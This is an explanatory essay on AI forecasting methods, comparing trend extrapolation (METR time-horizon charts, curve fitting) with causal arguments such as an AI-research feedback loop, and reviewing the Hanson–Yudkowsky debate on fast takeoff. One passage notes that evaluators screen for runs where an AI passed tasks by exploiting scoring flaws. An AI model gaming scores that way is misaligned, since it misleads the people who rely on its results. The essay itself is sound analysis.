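# Mechanism Arguments and Trend Extrapolation in AI Forecasting: How Each Persuades and How to Weigh Them

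## Two ways to argue about the future of AI

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Most arguments in the field take one of two forms. A trend argument extends a measured series into the future, mostly setting aside its causes. A mechanism argument states which causes will produce the predicted outcome and through which steps. Many forecasters use both, and both can lead to the same conclusion, but they go wrong in different ways and audiences may respond to them differently.

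### One claim from a curve and from causes

One argument that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research extrapolates from a trend. Researchers measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, puts the doubling time at five to seven months. If a system can now finish a task of one working day, a one-month project (21 working days) is about 4.4 doublings away, which takes 22 to 31 months. A one-year project (about 250 working days) is about eight doublings away, which takes 40 to 56 months. If most AI research consists of projects no longer than that, AI systems could do most of it within five years. The calculation does not depend on why the length of tasks has been growing.

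The other argument starts from how AI research is done. The research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, and AI systems already write code. A company that gives them more of this work gets better systems sooner, and it can then give those systems work that earlier ones could not do. This repeats until people do only a small part of the research. The argument does not depend on a trend, and by itself it does not predict a date. It can fail at any step. For example, experiments may need more computing power than the company has, or choosing which experiments to run may be hard to automate. Critics can therefore look for a weak step, whereas to dispute the first argument they have to explain why the trend should change.

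Researchers on business forecasting made much the same distinction half a century ago. Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, called methods "naive" if they rely only on past values of the quantity to be forecast. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, later defined extrapolation the same way. A causal method adds other variables that may affect the quantity. The forecaster chooses them, projects each one and works out what they imply. This helps only if the causes are easier to project than the outcome and the relation between them stays constant.

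Armstrong and Grohman tested both approaches on the American air travel market from 1963 to 1968. A model that carried forward the growth rate of the previous ten years missed by 19.3% on average. An equation that included price, speed and income missed by 5.8%. The Federal Aviation Administration's experts, who used their judgment to adjust past trends for expected changes in the economy, population and fares, missed by 28.1%. The most and least accurate forecasts both took causes into account, but only the most accurate used a method written down as an explicit procedure. The equation also relied on trends, because Armstrong and Grohman extended ten-year growth rates to get future values for price, speed, income and population. They built the equation after the events, so the size of its lead should be treated with some caution.

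A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with dates, and writers usually build it from several mechanism arguments. The review *Scenario Thinking Usage Among Development Actors* traces one school of scenario writing to the RAND Corporation in the 1960s and to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Writers in this school describe hypothetical sequences of events to draw attention to causes and decision points. Writers in another school start with an extrapolated trend and adjust it for unprecedented events, so a scenario can also be mostly a trend argument.

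### Inside view, outside view and reference class

Two more terms, the inside view and the outside view, come from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. What a publisher knows about the author, style and plot of a new novel is singular information, and what the publisher knows about the sales of novels in general is distributional information. Psychologists now call it the inside view when a forecaster uses singular information to predict from the details of the case at hand, and the outside view when a forecaster uses distributional information to predict from how similar cases turned out. The set of similar cases is the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky required that the new case belong meaningfully to this class and that the forecaster know, or be able to estimate, how outcomes in the class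 vary.

They thought that people rely far too heavily on the inside view, and they illustrated the problem with a building project. The building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and planners who think through the project piece by piece underestimate it. Someone who asks how long such projects usually take avoids this mistake without having to identify what might cause a delay. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, likewise blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which people anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

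Trend arguments often take the inside view, so the distinction between trend and mechanism arguments is not the same as the one between outside and inside views. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described the project on which he first noticed the latter distinction. His team knew how many chapters it had to write and how long the first two had taken, and it estimated the rest from that. Kahneman called this extrapolation a mistake and an example of the inside view, since the team was looking only at its own case. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also put "extrapolating trends and constructing scenarios" under the inside view, in a review that the economist Robin Hanson shared with a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005).

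People have since come to use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed what he had heard people call by each term. Trend extrapolation is on both lists. It counts as an outside view on its own, and as an inside view when it comes with an argument for choosing that trend. The outside list also includes deference to expert surveys and distrust of claims that sound weird. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he met involved a reference class, and he worried that the shared name gives the other methods a good reputation that only reference classes have earned. He recommended that people drop both terms and name the method they mean.

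### Contrasts that people run together

Much confusion about the two kinds of argument comes from treating three separate differences between forecasts as one. A forecast can rest on statistical or causal support, contain few details or many, and predict a future close to the present or far from it. People usually assume that these differences line up, so that a statistical forecast is also cautious and short on detail, while a causal one is also bold and detailed.

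In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human thought produces technological progress, so minds that run a million times faster should speed it up. His argument is causal, but he gave no date, growth rate or story. The calculation from task lengths is more concrete, although it contains no causes.

Forecasts based on statistics can be bold. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) took the outside view, using as his reference class the moments when growth jumped to a much faster rate, which he called singularities. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the pattern of these jumps, he inferred that another would be substantially overdue within a century, would take a few years at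 most, and would leave an economy that doubles every week to month, compared with around two decades now. Few scenario writers have predicted anything bolder.

Either kind of argument can therefore support fast or slow progress, as a set of simple examples shows.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend argument** | The length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every five to seven months, and it will go on doubling. | Past technologies rarely changed the growth rate of the whole economy, and AI will probably follow their record. |
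| **Mechanism argument** | AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. | Developers run short of data to train on, and larger systems stop improving as a result. |

The record of past technologies is a set of cases rather than a single curve, but it belongs in the top row because the forecaster still projects past outcomes forward without explaining what produced them. Hanson used this record in *Fund UberTool?*, a post about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another. He granted that tools often do this, but added that at most three such bursts of improvement in human history had substantially changed world economic growth rates.

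Hanson also had a mechanism for slow progress. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the mouse, set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced working systems years ahead of their time, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that a large community of builders and users has to accumulate them. A reader who rejects the Engelbart case as a precedent for AI can still find this argument plausible.

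### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The dispute over which kind of argument deserves more trust goes back to these two writers. Their best-known exchange took place on a blog in late 2008, but their positions were already visible on the mailing list in October 2005. Hanson had asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky (2005), replying under the same title, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, denied that any outside view of AI's arrival exists. He thought the method needs cases similar enough to be nearly independent draws from one distribution. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer.

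Hanson proposed a reference class anyway: all the times someone predicted an event and said it was unprecedented. One could then count how often the predicted events happened. Yudkowsky asked why the class should not instead be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005) answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view typically improves on it. He pointed to simple linear models that beat human intuition even though the world is not linear.

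Yudkowsky set out the limits of each method more carefully in *The Weak Inside View*, a November 2008 post. The detailed inside view works when every part of a problem is understood, as when an engineer calculates a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one. The outside view does better on problems that resemble many earlier ones, where planners are reliably too optimistic. He thought both methods fail when the underlying causes have changed enough to make a problem new in kind, and that we can then only reason about causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

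His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He would not have bet against someone who extended it from 2008 to 2015. He was less willing to extend it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because human engineers produce the trend and machines would by then have replaced them. A reader can test any trend argument by asking whether whatever generates the trend will change during the forecast period.

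In reply, Hanson listed among their points of agreement that mathematics and deep insight can be more powerful than trend fitting, and that long-term trends are only suggestive. He estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth jumps would not continue. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article in IEEE Spectrum, he also conceded that his theory was less testable than one in physics.

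Hanson objected to relying on untested ideas. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he argued that every forecast relies on some abstraction, which keeps a few features of a thing and ignores the others. No feature is deep or superficial in itself, because which features matter depends on the question. A hammer's weight and volume matter if you have to carry it, and its colour and texture matter if you want to hang it on a wall as an ornament. Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his own and few others had used them.

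In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the choice of reference class already contains most of the conclusion. Putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" was, he wrote, "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people did, or because one knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even for a poison that nobody has drunk yet.

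The rest of the debate supports him on this point. Hanson put AI in the same class as farming and industry, whose gains spread, so he expected AI's gains to spread too and no single project to end up dominant. Yudkowsky thought the only comparable event was the origin of life, in which one self-copying molecule gave rise to everything that followed. Their largest disagreement matched these classes. Hanson put the chance that a single AI program would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. Neither class has more than a handful of members, and no statistical procedure could have chosen between them.

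The same difficulty arises in ordinary forecasting. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a new book could be grouped with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hard-cover novels in general, and that a broad class gives better statistics but a poorer match. Sometimes it helps to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies can be compared by the percentage they run over budget, even though their costs can't usefully be compared. For some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, Kahneman and Tversky saw no class at all.

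This leaves Yudkowsky with a problem, since anyone can claim that a case is unique. He anticipated it in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue in which one speaker asks whether software managers will now claim that their projects are as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The other replies that such managers are fools. That is true, but it doesn't help forecasters tell whether they are making the same mistake, and Kahneman and Lovallo found that decision makers strongly tend to see their problems as unique. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever rejects a reference class, who can meet it by naming the cause that has changed. Yudkowsky did so by pointing to the speed and design of the minds that do the research.

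### The claim that listeners discount concrete pathways

One complaint arising from this dispute is that people give less weight to concrete causal pathways than to generic talk of exponential growth. On this view, a listener who readily accepts that AI is improving exponentially will balk at the claim that AI agents will take over a laboratory's coding, then its experiments, and then the design of the next system, even if both claims lead to the same forecast.

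The claim is partly about whether listeners discount causal pathways and partly about whether they are right to, which depends on how forecasts turn out. They could be right because each added step is another that can fail, and Hanson warned that errors accumulate quickly in reasoning about details. But the discount could be a serious mistake in a case like Yudkowsky's, where only someone who thinks about causes can see that the trend is about to change.

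Earlier writers give some reason to doubt even the first part. Tetlock and Mellers, in the review that Hanson circulated, reported that people overwhelmingly prefer the inside view and that scenarios easily lead them to believe in far-fetched outcomes. If so, concrete stories should persuade too well. The Foundation for American Innovation worries that curves persuade too little, and its essay attributes the repeated underestimation of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Neither observation is a test, which would require giving comparable listeners the same forecast and supporting it with a growth curve for some and a chain of causes for others.

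## How a trend argument works and where it breaks

A trend argument has six steps. The forecaster chooses a quantity, measures it, chooses a type of curve, fits the curve to the measurements, extends it past the last measurement, and translates the result into a claim that people care about. Statistics can settle most of the fitting, but the other steps depend on judgment. A curve can fit the data closely even if the forecaster got one of those other steps wrong.

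The best-known example in AI is the time-horizon chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, again measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople reposting the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a conclusion that depends on all six steps.

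### Choosing and measuring a quantity

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, scored by the percentage a system answers correctly. These scores are hard to extrapolate. They stop at 100%, so each series ends once systems get nearly everything right. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much later systems, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them. A rise from 60% to 80% also shows that one system is better than another but not by how much, since that depends on the difficulty of the extra questions it answered correctly.

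METR uses human working time instead, which has no upper limit and puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and times them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n completion times), which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. An AI system then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

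For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log₂ T)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, and a and b are fitted constants. p equals one half when a = b log₂ T, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

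The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length had been guessed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the whole line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

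Another weakness of the scale is that the logistic curve treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty varies with human time from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose about as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The GPT-4 models of 2023 had horizons of three to four minutes, so part of the rapid growth over the next two years may come from crossing this easier range. That can't explain growth since early 2025, because the best systems were already past 30 minutes by then.

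### Fitting the curve and extending it

An exponential trend has the form H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025, since updated), put d at about seven months from 2019 onward and reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

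The estimate of d depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far that year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, gave 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for systems since 2024. At METR's three rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year. A forecaster has to choose among them to extend the chart, and this choice matters far more than the 10% that ErnestScribbler found.

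The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For the revision, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end made the trend since 2023 steeper, and its doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although no AI system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the trend therefore describes a slightly different quantity.

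By spring 2026 the best systems were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best public systems could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

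The table lists that result alongside earlier ones. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| System | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
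| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

Extending the line requires only a logarithm. A work month is about 167 hours, and log₂ 167 is about 7.4, so a system with a one-hour horizon is 7.4 doublings away from month-long tasks. That is 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if each takes four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Starting from that date, the slower rate puts month-long tasks in mid-2029 and the faster rate in the second half of 2027. The same calculation from a 40-hour work week gives the last two columns below.

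| Doubling time | One hour to a work month (7.4 doublings) | A work week to a work month (2.1 doublings) | A work week to a work year (5.6 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 30 months | 8 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 27 months | 7 months | 20 months |

An error in the level shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target is. If every horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, the forecast is 1.2 doublings too optimistic, so at four months per doubling the target is reached about five months later than forecast. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. The gap between the first two rows is six months for a target two doublings away and 22 months for one 7.4 doublings away.

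So far the faster rate has been more accurate. In the 21 months from February 2025 to November 2026, a one-hour horizon would have grown to eight hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 38 hours, almost exactly a work week, if it doubled every four. METR changed the tasks during that period, so the faster rate fits less closely than it appears to, but it is hard to explain a fivefold gap by those changes alone.

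Forecasters who know the data well can still choose a rate that is too slow. Cotra, who now works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speedup was real, and gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Anthropic's next model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best systems were near the top of her range.

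A related series, which measures time horizons for systems that must answer without first writing out their reasoning, rose above its trend more sharply. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, their follow-up, puts that model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes.

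### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola becomes infinite at a particular date. The definition of a time horizon allows this, because a system that succeeded at least half the time on every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential stays finite at every date, so anyone who expects such a system must also expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

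METR rejected an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, because it saw no sign of slowing. The usual sigmoid is the logistic curve, this time with calendar time on the horizontal axis:

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the rate of growth, and m is the date of the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and the horizon is half of L. Long before m, the formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − m)), an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged. A forecaster therefore can't use early data to tell a ceiling of one month from a ceiling of ten years. METR likewise warns that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

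A good fit to past data is weak evidence for any of these curves, because a more flexible curve can always follow old data more closely. A more informative test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, ran this test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) on four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's horizon, Epoch's own index built from many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, scored their predictions of the later part, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the test. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data.

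Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, so its "linear" curve means exponential growth in hours, and its "exponential" curve means growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, including on single measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a system only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch had just a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

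*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws the opposite conclusion from METR's data. It fits a sigmoid and finds that the inflection point has already passed. It also proposes a model that separates the underlying system's abilities from those that reasoning adds, each with its own rate of improvement. This model puts the inflection point in the near future. Epoch divided the data in much the same way, but its second line keeps rising, whereas growth slows in the position paper's model. Epoch's test did not settle this disagreement because none of its eight curves was a sigmoid, although two of them could have shown a slowdown.

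Later measurements are more decisive, and they show that the claim that the inflection point had passed was wrong. If the horizon in hours follows a logistic curve and has passed its inflection point, the horizon can never double again, and its growth rate has fallen to less than half of the early rate. If the curve had passed this point by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours, it would have to level off below 10.7 hours, but the best systems now manage about a work week. If the logarithm of the horizon follows the sigmoid instead, the horizon may keep doubling after the inflection point, but each doubling should take longer than the last. The latest doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months), which is shorter than the 131 days that METR had found since 2023.

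The position paper's more modest argument holds up better. Its stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of its own. The algebra above supports that argument, because we can't tell from a curve that fits up to today how far away a ceiling is.

It is less clear whether growth is still accelerating. A doubling time of 110 days is longer than METR's January figure of 89 days for systems since 2024, though the tasks differ. On this evidence, the horizon has grown at a steady, fast rate since reasoning models arrived, much as Epoch's two lines would predict. Data from inside one company point to a further speedup. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.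 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and no change in the rate afterward. The speedup becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so the choice of which systems to plot can determine which curve fits.

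### The inputs behind a curve

A trend argument leaves out causes, but it still depends on them. AI systems improve because companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and find better methods. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes that these inputs will keep growing roughly as they did before, or that something else will make up the difference.

One survey method shows what happens when a forecaster overlooks this. In 2012, Robin Hanson described asking AI researchers he knew how far their subfields had moved toward human-level performance over the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. The responses he had collected by 2017 imply 372 years.

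During the 20 years before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Extrapolating the rate of progress from that period means assuming that inputs will keep growing as they did then. Over 372 years, or 18.6 periods of 20 years, a thousandfold increase per period multiplies computing power by about 10^56. A more careful calculation, which treats the falling price of computing and the growth of the world economy separately, gives about 10^53. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took around 10^23 arithmetic operations. If human-level AI took 10^53 times as many, it would need about 10^76 operations, vastly more than evolution used to produce human brains, and more than ordinary computers could perform with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth from the Sun.

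The extrapolation is valid only if each percentage point takes about as long as the last, which is probably not true of the researchers' percentages. Suppose one dollar grows by 10% a year. It takes 217 years to become a billion dollars and only another 24 to become ten billion. Someone who saw after 217 years that the account held a tenth of the ten-billion-dollar target, and extended that progress in a straight line, would expect to wait almost 2,000 more years. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. If the share of the problem that researchers have solved grows the same way, the first few percent can take most of the time.

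One could defend the 372-year estimate by arguing that computing power is not what holds AI back, and that researchers would lack the necessary ideas even with unlimited amounts of it. If so, much of the computing power behind the 10^76 figure would sit idle, and the figure would be little evidence of what human-level AI requires. Hanson could not easily use this defense, because he has suggested that better hardware is a large part of what lets researchers find better algorithms. The survey answers were also unstable. A larger survey in 2016 gave 36 years by the same method, or 142 years among people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. In that survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, so a straight line was the wrong way to extrapolate from their answers.

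The time-horizon chart also depends on inputs it doesn't show. Training compute for leading systems has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and the long-run horizon has grown at about the same pace. Extrapolating the trend 52 months to month-long tasks therefore assumes that training compute grows 100- to 400-fold. If computing prices kept falling at their historical rate, that would provide only about a fourfold increase, and companies would have to provide most of the rest by spending more. If they stopped raising their spending, the trend would lose a cause it had depended on from the start, and the earlier data points would have shown no sign of the change.

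Growth since 2024 has been faster than growth in total compute. A 3.6-month doubling time means a tenfold increase each year, so something else must have contributed. One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which developers make correct answers more likely by rewarding the system for them. It used little computing power at first, and companies could increase its share quickly. That share cannot grow forever, so some forecasters expected in early 2026 that the doubling time would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. The November figures do not yet show this slowdown.

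Another candidate is the work of AI systems themselves. In its study of Anthropic, METR judged that most of the acceleration there probably came from AI doing AI research. Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind when he declined to extend Moore's law past the point where machines replace human engineers. A forecaster can still use the curve after such a change, but needs a reason beyond the older data.

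### From task length to general ability

The last step is to infer something about the world from the number, for example that an AI with a horizon of one work month can do a month of anyone's job. The obvious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with complete instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. Companies can train AI on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than on other work.

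METR agrees with much of this and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

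METR replies that if horizons in other kinds of work start lower but double at a similar rate, they will follow the same path later. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data for many of these areas were weaker than METR's own. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which would take three years at the latest rate and almost six if each doubling took seven months.

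In its November 2026 update, METR tested models' judgment directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks matter for the forecast that AI will take over AI research, because a research team has to decide what is worth trying and whether the result is any good. But results from a single date can't show how fast the gap is closing.

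Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is widening. He compared METR-style horizons that forecasters estimate from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the work their own staff give to AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best systems of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

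A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would reach month-long tasks in real work a year and a half later than the chart suggests at the latest doubling rate, or three years later if the doubling time is seven months. A widening gap would damage the forecast far more, because no fixed delay could account for it and METR's reply would fail. Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers four months at one company, and he compares it with converted benchmark scores instead of horizons that METR measured. Critics have also objected that some of the logged tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam's evidence rules out reading the chart as a measure of ordinary work, but it covers too short a period to establish a slower trend.

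## How a mechanism argument works and where it breaks

The mechanism argument that AI will speed up its own development describes a feedback loop. AI systems do research tasks, which raises total research effort. More effort produces better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more ability from the same computing power. Better software makes AI systems more capable, so they can do more research. Few forecasters deny that each link exists, but they disagree about how strong the links are. If the links are weak, the loop slows down with every turn instead of speeding up, and we can't tell which will happen from a description in words.

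### The loop with hardware held fixed

The simplest model keeps the stock of computer chips constant and lets only software improve. Let R be all the research done so far and S the quality of the software. In suitable units:

S = R^r

dR/dt = S

In the first equation, software quality is cumulative research raised to the power r, so r measures the returns to research. In the second, the speed of research is proportional to software quality, which assumes that AI does all the research.

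To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
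|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. With r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so at least one of the two equations must stop holding before then, but the model doesn't show when.

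Early data would not easily show which case we are in. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 10.7 months, and if r is 0.8, it takes 14.3. METR's estimates of how long its time horizons take to double differ by more than that, depending on which years it includes. Yet a thousandfold improvement takes about six years if r is 1.2 and about 25 years if r is 0.8.

### Estimates of r and the shortage of computing power

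*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, estimates r in two ways. The first compares growth in the number of papers published in a field, a stand-in for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they were very uncertain.

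The second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of two thirds in research, roughly its share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, r is about 0.96.

Neither method measures research effort well. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that heavily inspired the residual connections used in language models. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research the company draws on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress.

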